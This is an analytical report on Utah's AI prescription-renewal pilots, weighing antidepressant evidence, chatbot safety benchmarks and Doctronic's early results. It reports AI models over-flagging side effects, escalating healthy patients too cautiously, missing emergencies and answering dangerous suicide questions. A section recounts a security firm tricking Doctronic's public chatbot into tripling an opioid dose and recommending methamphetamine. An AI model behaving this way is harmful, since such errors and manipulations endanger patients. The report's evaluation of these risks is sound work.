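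Taking an unnecessary antidepressant for a few more months probably does most people little harm. Participants in the ANTLER trial reported on 13 physical symptoms that the drugs can cause, and the two groups' scores hardly differed at any point in the year. That finding may not apply to everyone, because people who tolerate a drug badly tend to stop taking it long before three years. The trial also left out paroxetine, venlafaxine and escitalopram, all of which Legion's AI may renew, and only 6% of the people invited responded.

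### Stopping well, and what a six-month visit can do

Patients who want to stop taking an antidepressant have better options than not renewing it. In December 2025, *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a network meta-analysis, a method that compares several treatments at once even if no single trial tested them all. It pooled 76 trials with 17,379 participants, most of whom had recovered from depression. Continuing at the usual dose and tapering over more than four weeks with psychological support each roughly halved the risk of relapse compared with stopping abruptly. Slow tapering without that support showed no clear advantage over stopping abruptly, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

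In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, Christiaan Vinkers, a psychiatrist at Amsterdam UMC, calls the review the most comprehensive so far of stopping strategies, but cautions that the certainty of the evidence is mixed. The result fits ANTLER fairly well, since patients in that trial tapered over about two months without added psychological support, and many relapsed.

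Legion's AI cannot offer any of this because it is not allowed to change a dose. A patient who is ready to stop therefore depends on the clinician visit that the pilot requires at least every six months.

AJMC (2025), a health care news site, quotes a commentator on the meta-analysis who wants guidelines to promote "regular treatment reviews" and individual plans for coming off the drugs. A visit every six months is often enough for such reviews. It would give a patient who has recovered from a single episode a chance to discuss stopping within the period that guidelines recommend. But the clinician has to raise the subject. The published accounts of Utah's rule specify how often the visit must happen but not what it must cover, so a clinician could spend it confirming that the patient feels fine.

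*Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication* reports a Dutch trial in which researchers tried to get patients off antidepressants they appeared not to need. Most had been taking the drugs for many years. Only 6% of the intervention group stopped, compared with 8% of the control group. This weakens the over-treatment argument against Legion a little, because it suggests that many such patients would have stayed on their antidepressants under human care too. It also suggests that a visit every six months will not change much unless it comes with a taper and support.

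In the ANTLER trial, 39% of the patients who stayed on their antidepressant relapsed within a year. The timing of those relapses implies that about 19% had relapsed by week 19 and 28% by week 28. If Legion's patients are similar, roughly a quarter could relapse in the six months between visits, which is a long time for a relapse to go unnoticed.

Many of those relapses would be mild. The researchers defined a relapse as two weeks of low mood or lost interest plus one other symptom, such as poor sleep, and the group's average depression score stayed low all year. Still, a patient with a mild relapse may need a different dose or drug, and another 90 days of the same tablets could delay the change. The AI's questions matter most for these patients. It would question them roughly monthly if they get 30-day supplies, but only about once between visits if they get 90-day supplies. Either would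 be an improvement on a clinic that renews for a year without asking anything.

### What happens when the supply runs out

The Utah Department of Commerce argues that faster renewals help patients get their medication without delay and keep up with their treatment. The effect of a delay depends on the drug and how long the patient goes without it.

Stopping an antidepressant can cause withdrawal symptoms within days, including dizziness, nausea and anxiety. Henssler and colleagues' *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (2024), the most influential estimate of how often this happens, pooled 79 studies covering about 21,000 patients. About 31% of people had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant, compared with 17% after stopping a placebo. The researchers concluded that the drugs themselves cause symptoms in about 15% of patients. About 3% of people who stopped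 an antidepressant had severe symptoms.

The risk varied by drug. Venlafaxine, desvenlafaxine and escitalopram produced symptoms more often than other drugs did, and paroxetine's symptoms were among the most severe. Legion's AI is allowed to renew all four.

Moncrieff and colleagues think these figures are far too low. They point out that most of the studies relied on patients to mention symptoms without being asked, and that the average patient had taken the drug for less than six months. When they kept only the five studies that had asked about withdrawal systematically, 55% of patients had symptoms. But that estimate comes from only 601 people, has a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 81%, and doesn't account for symptoms that would also have followed a placebo.

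Henssler's team replied in *Double counting, double standards* (Baethge, Bschor and Henssler, 2025). They corrected several errors their critics had found, reran the analysis and still got 31%. They also argued that the five studies mostly involved the drugs with the worst withdrawal symptoms, and that nobody has yet shown that longer treatment makes withdrawal more likely.

Another meta-analysis, *Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Kalfas, Tsapekos, Butler and colleagues, 2025), examined 50 randomized trials and supports the lower estimates, at least for average severity. A week after stopping an antidepressant, patients had about one more symptom on a standard checklist than people who had continued the drug or stopped a placebo. Dizziness was the most common symptom.

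The 15% estimate is probably too low for Legion's patients. Most will be long-term users, the group researchers know least about, and patients who run out of tablets stop abruptly. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a clinical guideline, warns that up to half of patients may have symptoms after stopping long-term treatment, especially if they stop abruptly. It describes most cases as mild to moderate and over within a few weeks. It remains uncertain whether stopping abruptly is worse. Henssler's analysis found no difference between sudden and gradual stopping, but the researchers cautioned that this was not a firm conclusion because the studies varied so much, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

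A late renewal usually means a short gap in treatment. *Loss of responsiveness on reinstatement of antidepressants after treatment interruption* (Majkic and Taylor, 2025) describes a trial of a similar gap, in which researchers secretly replaced the antidepressants of 192 patients with a placebo for five to eight days and then restarted the drugs. Depression scores rose sharply during the break in patients on sertraline or paroxetine, but not in those on fluoxetine, which leaves the body much more slowly. Once the patients were back on their drugs, their scores were no worse than before. A week without sertraline may therefore be miserable for some people, but it does not seem to cause lasting harm.

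Longer gaps are more worrying, though the evidence is poor. Majkic and Taylor found ten small studies of people who had stopped an antidepressant that worked and later restarted it. Across the studies, between 4% and 57% did not respond the second time. The 57% figure comes from only 23 patients, who had been off the drug for about a year on average. Most people in these studies restarted because their illness had come back, so the results are weak evidence about a patient whose renewal is two weeks late.

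Yau, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Noncontinuous use of antidepressant in adults with major depressive disorders*, followed 189 patients in ordinary treatment in Hong Kong who had just started an antidepressant. Among patients who missed more than 15 days in the first six months, or whose records showed inconsistent use, 34.5% had a relapse or a new episode within a year, compared with 5.9% of the others.

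That difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the gaps caused the relapses. Patients may stop taking their tablets because they are getting worse. These were also new patients, whom Legion would mostly turn away. Slow renewals don't appear among the main reasons for the gaps. Nearly three quarters of the patients with gaps had missed follow-up appointments, and others had side effects or felt better. An AI might have kept some of them supplied, but it would also have made it easier to keep missing appointments.

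Faster renewal is therefore a modest benefit for most patients. The psychiatry department at Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center tells patients to allow two business days. A patient who asks such a clinic for a renewal a week before running out should have no gap in treatment. Legion's service would help most when the clinic is much slower, or when a patient taking a drug such as venlafaxine asks on the last day.

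A gap could also produce symptoms that are hard for the AI to interpret. If a patient runs out of paroxetine and opens the app four days later feeling dizzy and anxious, the cause could be withdrawal, a side effect or the start of a relapse. If the AI treats the symptoms as a warning sign, it will send the case to a clinician and prolong the gap that may have caused them. Legion could avoid this by first asking when the patient took the last tablet and giving priority to cases that follow a gap.

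### Renewals by pharmacists, nurses and assistants

Many clinics already let someone other than the prescriber handle renewals, usually under physician-approved rules. This is the closest human equivalent to what Utah is testing. Researchers have mostly measured how much time this practice saves and have seldom checked whether the renewal decisions were right.

Ferrell, Aspy and Mold (2006), in *Management of Prescription Refills in Primary Care*, did check. They audited five practices in Oklahoma:

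| Who made the decision | Written protocol | Errors | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | No | 0% | $0.21 |
| Physician | No | 0% | $0.82 |
| Medical assistant | No | 0% | $0.10 |
| Licensed practical nurse | Yes | 4% | $0.11 |
| Medical assistant | Yes | 10% | $0.36 |

Both practices with a written protocol made more errors than the three without one. Five practices are too few to show that protocols cause errors, and those two were also the only ones with electronic records. But the table gives reason to doubt that good rules guarantee good decisions. Ferrell and colleagues recommend that physicians train the staff who make these decisions and give them feedback. Legion's first 250 cases could serve the same purpose if the company uses the reviewers' disagreements to improve the system.

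Utah's thresholds look demanding by comparison. An error rate of 4% or 10% would very probably keep Legion's AI in the first stage, which it can leave only if fewer than 2% of its decisions differ from the clinician's. But the two measures are not the same, because an auditor who checks a decision against the patient's chart may find mistakes that a reviewer with only the AI's information would miss.

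A more recent study, *Pharmacist-Managed Refill Service Impacts on Clinician Workload and Medication Interventions* (Hurley-Kim, Keyvani and colleagues, 2023), followed pharmacists at a group of Los Angeles clinics that mainly serves people on low incomes. Over a year the pharmacists handled 1,683 routine refill requests at about ten an hour, and they dealt with 88% of their cases within 48 hours. In 36% of cases they recommended further action, usually because the patient was due for an appointment or a laboratory test.

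In 81 of the 1,255 cases, or about one in 15, the pharmacists found a problem with the treatment itself. Often the dose was too high or too low. In 17 instances the patient was taking a drug that seemed unnecessary, so a renewal check can sometimes catch over-treatment. Three months later, the patients' own clinicians had acted on fewer than half of the recommendations about treatment.

Pharmacy Times' *Case Study* describes a similar service at University Hospitals in Cleveland, which two pharmacists ran for six clinics. They could see each patient's chart and compared the requested dose with the prescriber's latest notes. The service's coordinator estimated that it turned down about a third of requests, commonly because they were duplicates, named the wrong prescriber, or asked for a drug that a doctor had already stopped. A photograph of a pill bottle would not show that a doctor had stopped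 the drug or, as with the fictional Ogden teacher, changed the dose.

Delegating prescription renewals saves physicians time. Medication Review Inc.'s *Expanding Access* (2025) summarizes a 2022 study in which pharmacists took over refills and insurance approvals. This freed hundreds of hours for physicians and staff and reduced after-hours work, although the results varied between clinics. In *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, a physician whose renewals now go to remote nurse practitioners calls the arrangement "a life changer." The physician also valued how the nurse practitioners checked past records and noticed patients whom nobody had seen for a year and a half.

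None of these studies gives separate results for psychiatric drugs. The Los Angeles service probably renewed many antidepressants, since its list of excluded drugs does not mention them. It required a visit within the past 12 months, a window twice as long as Utah allows, and it allowed up to 180 days' supply.

Psychiatric services seem to be more cautious. ACBHD's *Clinical Psychiatric Pharmacist Scope of Practice*, a protocol for a county mental health service in California, lets a pharmacist help manage psychiatric drugs only after a psychiatrist has fully evaluated the patient and judged the arrangement suitable. At Texas Tech, staff check that the patient has an appointment and renew the drug only until that date. Both policies keep the renewal within a clinic that knows the patient, whereas Legion's service will also accept people whose prescribers have no connection with the company.

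*How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2021) says that most of the medicines patients use are on renewed prescriptions, but that few researchers have studied how doctors renew them. It is therefore hard to say how good an AI would have to be to match ordinary care.

### How much patients' answers can reveal

Legion's AI will often have to rely on what patients say, whereas a pharmacist with a full chart can check part of it. Kious warned that the chatbot may ask the wrong question, and that patients may not recognize a side effect, may say whatever gets the drug fastest, or may change their answers and try again. Human clinicians also depend on patients' answers, as Kious acknowledged, but they can notice what a patient leaves out and how the patient looks and behaves.

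Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, replied that no single answer is enough to obtain treatment. He also pointed to the limits on which drugs and patients are eligible, the AI's safety screens, the pharmacist, and the option of referring a case to a clinician. Several of these safeguards are useful, but most do not show how the patient is feeling. An ID check can prove that the right person is asking, and a short list of permitted drugs limits the damage from a mistake, but neither would reveal that the patient is suicidal.

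Asking several questions helps only if they fail independently. If two questions each missed 30% of people with early mania, and the misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But a man who feels wonderful and wants his venlafaxine renewed is likely to give a reassuring answer to both, so together the questions could still miss close to 30%.

Self-report can work well under the right conditions. ANTLER excluded anyone who was already depressed using a computerized interview that patients completed by themselves, and it relied on patients' answers to identify relapses. A chatbot could reasonably ask about low mood in much the same way. However, ANTLER's participants had little reason to hide their symptoms, whereas Legion's patients will know that a worrying answer may delay their prescription.

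The number of symptoms patients report also depends on how they are asked. Moncrieff and colleagues cite a trial of a chiropractic treatment in which active questioning found 88 times as many adverse events as waiting for patients to mention them. But detailed checklists overcount withdrawal symptoms. In one study that Baethge and colleagues cite, 44% of people reported withdrawal symptoms on a checklist after they stopped taking a placebo. Legion's AI should therefore ask about specific symptoms, but it will then raise many false alarms.

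Suicidal thoughts and mania are harder to detect than low mood. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within days, so a patient who truthfully denies them may have them later the same week. Some people also conceal them for fear of being hospitalized. People with mania often do not believe they are ill. Legion has published no figure for how many such patients its questions would identify. Results for a standard questionnaire would be only a rough guide, because its sensitivity can change with the wording, the cut-off score and the type of patient.

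Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 1,000 patients are suicidal or manic, and that a fairly good questionnaire catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The AI would escalate eight of the 10 and miss two. It would also escalate about 50 patients who were neither, so only about one escalation in seven would be necessary. If Utah counted the unnecessary escalations as disagreements, the agreement rate would be only about 95%.

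Clinicians could measure the real figure by phoning some patients soon after the AI had screened them, without knowing what it had decided. A random sample would contain very few patients in danger, so the clinicians would need to include extra people with a history of suicidal thoughts or a family history of bipolar disorder. The calls would also show how often patients tell a person something they did not tell the chatbot, which clinicians cannot learn from the typed answers alone.

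## Tests of chatbots on medication safety and suicide risk

Nobody has published a comparison of that kind for Legion's AI, but researchers have tested other chatbots on some of the tasks it handles, such as recognizing suicidal thoughts, spotting side effects and checking a drug against a patient's other medicines. The best recent models do well on most of these tasks, sometimes better than clinicians. They are less reliable when a warning sign is indirect, or when the right answer depends on a detail elsewhere in the patient's record. Legion hasn't named its model, so these results are only a guide to what a good system could do, and Legion's may be better or worse.

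### Recognizing suicidal thoughts

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests so far. Thirty-three models talked to 200 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Another AI model played the patients, 160 of whom were suicidal, harming themselves, suffering domestic violence or misusing drugs or alcohol. Many revealed the danger only gradually. An AI judge graded each conversation against a checklist. Six clinicians rated 151 conversations, and the judge matched their consensus on 94% of the items.

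The models scored from 52 to 96 out of 100 for handling risk, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. Almost all showed sound clinical judgment. They differed much more in how well they asked the questions needed to understand a risk, where the average score was 80 and the lowest was 22. A weak model could therefore sound kind and sensible without finding out how much danger the patient was in.

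Clinicians also found it hard to rate the severity of suicide risk, and two of them rating the same conversation agreed only 66% of the time. Most disagreements across the four types of risk were between neighboring levels, particularly "high" and "imminent". Any suicidal thoughts should rule out an automatic renewal, so Legion's AI doesn't need to distinguish between those two levels, but the clinician who takes over the case does.

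K-Bench probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Its simulated patients wrote much like real chatbot users in a comparison, but none of those real users had any apparent risk. The simulated patients also weren't trying to get a prescription, which can give people a reason to hide symptoms.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got worse results from some recent models in *Large language models for late-life depression*. They gave three chatbots 90 questions from fictional older adults and caregivers, and two psychiatrists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Thirty of the questions described someone who needed emergency help. GPT-5.5 Instant recommended something less urgent in five of the 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight, and the Chinese model Seed2.0 Pro in 11.

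The results may differ partly because these chatbots had to answer immediately, while the models in K-Bench could ask more questions. Thirty questions is also a small sample, and most of the authors work outside psychiatry, in fields such as plastic surgery and tourism, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The chatbots' inconsistency is a more useful finding. When the researchers asked 30 of the questions again, even the best chatbot gave clinically different advice on three. A patient who submits the same request to Legion twice might also get two different decisions.

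Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service soon after its launch in January 2026, using 60 invented cases in 16 versions each. In a separate set of 14 suicide cases, a banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared for only four. For one patient it appeared in all 16 answers, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results it appeared in none. The banner was also less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for those who had not, although a clinician would want it to be more reliable for them.

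The study's best-known figure, that the service underestimated 52% of emergencies, matters less here. It comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service made no such errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke. OpenAI may since have fixed the banner, but its failure is a good argument against leaving a crisis alert to a model when a simple rule could trigger it every time.

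Newer models have surpassed many of the older results on suicide risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes earlier chatbots as adequate when risk was very low or very high but unreliable in between. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, regardless of urgency. In K-Bench, chatbots' average overall scores were less than half a point lower for patients in imminent danger than for those at low risk.

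In a study described in *Beyond the Flag* (2026), Kalinich and colleagues tested how well 127 models that anyone can download detect suicidal thoughts. Newer and larger models did better, but versions trained for medicine or mental health had no reliable advantage over the general models they came from. For Legion, using a recent model is probably more important than using a specialized one.

Legion's system may also be less safe than the consumer app made by the same AI company, because developers usually connect to a model through a programming interface, which may lack some of the app's safeguards. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, asking each one 100 times through the programming interface and 100 times through the app.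 Clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question directly. The chatbots gave direct answers to the most dangerous questions 25% of the time through the programming interface and 5% of the time in the apps.

That comparison shows a worst case, because the researchers gave the models no safety instructions through the programming interface. They expect results for products with their own instructions to fall between the two figures. Renewing prescriptions doesn't require discussing suicide methods, so Legion could block its chatbot from giving such answers and show the patient the crisis line.

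### Side effects and questions about a drug

Older models tended to report side effects where none were described. Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2024), in *Lived Experience Not Found*, gave nine models 239 Reddit posts about psychiatric drugs and asked whether each described a harmful reaction. The most accurate, Claude 3 Opus, was right 77% of the time without worked examples, but it raised a false alarm on 42% of the posts that described no such reaction. Claude 3 Haiku did so on 97% of them, and its accuracy was 56%, about the same as answering "yes" for every post.

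These models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better. But the posts were also hard to label. The two doctors and one medical student who labeled them initially reached unanimous agreement on only 48%. A short message often doesn't contain enough information to show whether a drug caused a symptom. Legion's AI can ask when the symptom began and whether the patient has missed any doses, which gives it an advantage. But if it is as cautious as the 2024 models, it will send a large share of healthy patients to clinicians.

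Patients may also ask the chatbot about their medicine. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, tested answers to 38 questions about escitalopram, one of the drugs on Legion's formulary. Ten psychiatrists rated the answers given by ChatGPT and by the team's own model, which drew only on patient education material. They rated about 83% of ChatGPT's answers and 84% of the specialized model's as safe.

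The other 17% of ChatGPT's answers include some that the psychiatrists were unsure about. The average scores imply that they considered about 5% of all answers unsafe and were unsure about 11%. The psychiatrists often disagreed, and the study included no answers written by clinicians, so it's hard to say whether a psychiatrist's answers would have scored higher. ChatGPT's answers date from mid-2025, and OpenAI has since updated its models.

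The specialized model declined 12 of the original 50 questions because its sources did not contain an answer. A renewal chatbot should also decline such questions and pass them to a pharmacist or clinician.

### Interactions and prescription checks

Ordinary rule-based software is a better tool than a language model for finding drug interactions, because it finds every interaction in its database. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested three older or smaller language models on 750 scenarios that pharmacists had checked. When a list contained four to six drugs and one interacting pair, the models found the pair 69% to 80% of the time. Newer models would probably score higher, but a company has little reason to rely on one when it can look up interactions in a database.

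Checking a whole prescription takes more judgment, but the better models had caught up with pharmacists by 2025. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), pharmacists got 83% to 90% of multiple-choice questions right, depending on their seniority. Grok 4 got 94%, and two other models got 92%. Some smaller models scored below 70%, so a company that chose a small model to save money could lose much of this ability.

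*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a test of an AI on the records of 277 patients in England, chosen to cover a wide range of complexity and risk. The AI recognized every patient who had a medication problem, but it also flagged 17% of those who had none. It identified all the problems and the right response to them in only 47% of patients. When it made mistakes, it usually had the drug facts right but applied them badly to the patient, for example by following a standard guideline that didn't suit that person.

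Legion's AI mainly needs to recognize that a problem exists, because a clinician handles the rest. The English result is therefore more encouraging than the 47% suggests. But false alarms would be a serious problem. At the English system's rate, Legion's AI would stop about 170 of every 1,000 safe requests for clinicians to review. Legion's patients are younger and healthier, which should reduce false alarms. But its AI may have only a photograph and the patient's answers, while the English system had full medical records.

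More recent models still make some basic mistakes. *RxEval* (2026), a test of how 16 models recommend medicines, includes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored an allergy or a current drug that was plainly in the record. In other cases, the models failed to recognize impaired kidney function from laboratory results. These examples don't show how often such errors occur. The laboratory errors matter little for Legion because its agreement excludes drugs that need new tests, but overlooking a current drug could matter for almost any drug on its formulary.

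None of these studies tested the decision Legion's AI has to make, which is whether to renew an antidepressant for a patient who seems stable. Doctronic's best-known test didn't either, because it used urgent-care cases, in which patients had new complaints. In that test, the company's AI chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99% of cases and reached the same diagnosis in four out of five, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The only published figures on an AI's renewal decisions seem to come from Doctronic's patients in Utah.

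### Where AI has reduced errors

The best evidence of benefit comes from AI working alongside a professional. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a trial in which hospital pharmacists looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 complex cases, once with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and once without. With the AI's help, they were 1.5 times as accurate on errors that could cause serious harm. Current models are considerably stronger, so the benefit could now be larger.

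A customized AI at a working pharmacy cut near-misses (errors that staff catch before they harm anyone) by about a third, according to Stanford business school research reported by PYMNTS. The AI worked within tight limits, and a person still checked prescriptions at dispensing. Broader models without those conditions had error rates 50% to 400% higher than the existing systems. These results support Utah's choice of a short formulary but are weaker support for removing the clinician later.

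Results from ordinary clinics are less impressive. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 visits to clinics in Kenya in 2024. The AI fully corrected a risk in the clinician's notes in 8.0% of visits and made a harmful recommendation in 7.8%. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final record. Clinicians did not always reject bad advice, which is a reason to worry that Legion's reviewers may not either.

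A later randomized trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the result slightly favored the AI, but it was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the AI. The trial is reassuring about safety when a clinician makes the final decision, but it can't show what would happen if an AI decided alone.

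### The security test of Doctronic's chatbot

Early in 2026, Mindgard, a London firm that sells AI security testing, deliberately misled Doctronic's medical chatbot and got it to repeat false claims about vaccines, triple the usual dose of an opioid and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said the targets were among the easiest of his career, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

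Mindgard told Doctronic about the problem on 23 January. Two days later, Doctronic's support desk sent an automated message saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that request too. Mindgard then gave its report to Axios, which published the story on 4 March. Doctronic told Axios that it welcomes such research and regularly runs similar tests itself.

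Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, which is probably not the system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Doctronic and OAIP both say the renewal system is different, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026). Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that the firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed. The two systems could still share a model or some instructions, so the test has some relevance to the pilot, but it doesn't show that anyone could have obtained a prescription.

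Some news coverage blurred this distinction. Axios' opening sentence described the target as the system "powering Utah's new prescription refill bot", although the article later explained that the researchers used the public chatbot. PYMNTS wrote that researchers had pushed the system to triple "a patient's opioid dosage" and listed this among Doctronic's "mishaps". Mindgard's test changed what a chatbot wrote, and none of these reports describes a real patient whose dose changed.

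Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, argues that dangerous text from the chatbot need not lead to a dangerous prescription. He says the Utah system takes the name of the drug from the patient's medical records, checks the dose against outside databases, and can renew only drugs on a fixed list. According to him, a user might persuade the chatbot to say it will prescribe an opioid, but the rest of the software would block the prescription. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, says a second AI monitors the conversations for risky behavior.

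This is a good answer to the opioid example if the system works as Pavelle describes. OAIP largely accepts it. The office told MedCity News that it knew about this kind of risk before the pilot began, so it required several layers of protection. It also called independent security testing valuable. The obvious next step would be to let an outside firm test the renewal system itself and publish the result.

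### What fixed rules can and cannot prevent

Legion's formulary gives similar protection. Its AI cannot lawfully renew an opioid, and ordinary software can enforce that limit whatever the chatbot writes. Other problems are harder to prevent with a rule:

| Problem in the conversation | What a fixed rule can do |
|---|---|
| The chatbot offers an opioid | Block it, because the drug is not on the formulary |
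| The chatbot offers a higher dose | Block it, if the software takes the dose from a reliable record |
| The patient admits to suicidal thoughts | Escalate every time, however the chatbot interprets the answer |
| The patient only hints at suicidal thoughts | Very little, unless a direct question brings them out |
| The patient takes an interacting drug | Block the renewal, if the software has a full list of the patient's drugs |
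| The patient is manic but sounds well | Very little beyond simple triggers, such as hardly sleeping |

The rules about doses and interactions depend on good records. Doctronic says it checks earlier prescriptions in a state database, but Legion may accept a photograph of a label, which can be out of date.

The AI could approve a permitted drug for someone who should not have it, even with perfect records and no one manipulating the chatbot. The tests in which models missed indirect signs or overlooked part of a record are therefore more relevant to Legion than the opioid example.

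Legion's narrow task also makes some of the bad results less relevant. Its AI doesn't have to choose a drug, manage an asthma attack or decide how severe a suicide risk is before it escalates. Vowels and colleagues point out that general chatbots usually can't verify a user's identity or location, which makes it hard to send help. But Legion checks each patient's ID and accepts only people in Utah, so a clinician should at least be able to reach a patient in danger.

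Only a test of Legion's finished system could show how well these parts work together. In K-Bench, instructions to behave more like a therapist lowered the risk score in 37 of 61 comparisons, and giving a model more time to reason lowered it in 21 of 30. Most of these changes were small, but they show that a sensible adjustment can make a system slightly worse. Vowels and colleagues recommend testing the model, its instructions and its settings together. This strengthens the case for repeating the staged review whenever any of them changes.

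None of these studies measured how well a model detects mania. A recent model might well detect it in the fictional man in Salt Lake City, since psychiatry textbooks describe his signs, but there seems to be no published figure for how often it would.

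## Results and disputes from Utah's earlier Doctronic pilot

Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in Utah around the start of 2026. Its pilot provides the nearest evidence of how an AI handles real patients who want their tablets, which test cases can't show. OAIP supervises both Doctronic and Legion, and in both pilots clinicians check fewer cases as the AI builds up a record. Doctronic's original formulary has 192 entries, including all but two (trazodone and mirtazapine) of the 13 drugs that TechRepublic names for Legion.

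The results so far are mildly encouraging. Doctronic's physicians agreed with most of the AI's decisions, and after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. But Utah's percentages come from a small sample, and they cover a period when a physician checked every renewal before it went out.

### How Doctronic's service works

OAIP, DOPL and Doctronic signed their contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January. Medical Economics (2026) reported that week that patients pay $4 per renewal and get a free video visit if the AI doesn't clear them.

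Under the contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, much as Legion's patients will. The software then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over. The search should catch an outdated label like the fictional Ogden teacher's.

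Next, the AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

Doctronic's contract has three stages, like Legion's. Physicians check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. But the contract sets no minimum agreement rate for moving from one stage to the next. Legion's agreement improves on this by setting thresholds of 98% and 99%.

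### The first five months

Utah published its main set of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Fierce Healthcare gives the fullest account of what the physicians made of those decisions. For every 100 requests, its percentages work out roughly like this:

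| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither approved on the information gathered | 2 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI on about 85 of every 100 requests. TechTarget's headline, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, is fair, though there was still considerable disagreement. More than half of it came from the AI being too cautious, which is the safer kind of mistake.

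The two requests in 100 that neither physician approved are more worrying. Many of these patients might have been fine, since a physician who wants more information doesn't necessarily think the renewal would cause harm. But at the same rate, an unsupervised AI would send out about 200 such renewals for every 10,000 requests.

The agreement rate for Doctronic's approvals rises from 91% to 97% if either physician's agreement counts. Counting this way can only raise the rate. The second physician reviewed cases the first had questioned but apparently not those the first had approved, where a second review would probably have produced some new objections.

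Utah told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is plausible, since the second physician overruled the first in about two thirds of the questioned cases. But those were presumably the hardest cases, so they can't show how often physicians agree on ordinary ones. Neither the state's presentation nor Fierce Healthcare reports how often reviewers agreed with each other or how this was measured.

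Fierce Healthcare also gives no total number of requests. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, it would be about 89% to 93%. There may be fewer patients than requests, because Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, says many patients return immediately to renew a second or third drug.

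Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that it knows the AI is sometimes too cautious. That would please patients and save physicians' time, but the AI could also approve more requests that need a physician. The published results predate any such change, so Utah would need new results for the adjusted version.

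### Harms, complaints and benefits

About three months into the pilot, before the May results, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk."

This is good news, but it mostly shows that the AI and a physician were safe together. The office's account of complaints mentions customer-support inquiries unrelated to safety but doesn't give their number.

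There is even less evidence of benefit. The Utah Department of Commerce said in its January announcement that the pilot was tracking whether patients got their medicines on time and kept taking them, as well as satisfaction and cost. By the three-month update, OAIP and Doctronic had agreed to focus on safety first and study most of these outcomes later. The office had only anecdotes, such as reports that patients valued help in other languages and that some pharmacists found the service convenient.

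### Reports that should exist by now

OAIP has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results but doesn't seem to have published any findings. This evaluation is separate from the outside vetting that OAIP now promises for new proposals, which won't show whether Doctronic's physicians judged their own company's AI too leniently. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported on the state's wider plans in early October.

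The Utah Legislature requires OAIP to report its findings and outcomes to the Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November each year. That report should cover Doctronic, the office's most closely watched pilot. As of early December, neither the 2026 report nor any news coverage of it appears to be available.

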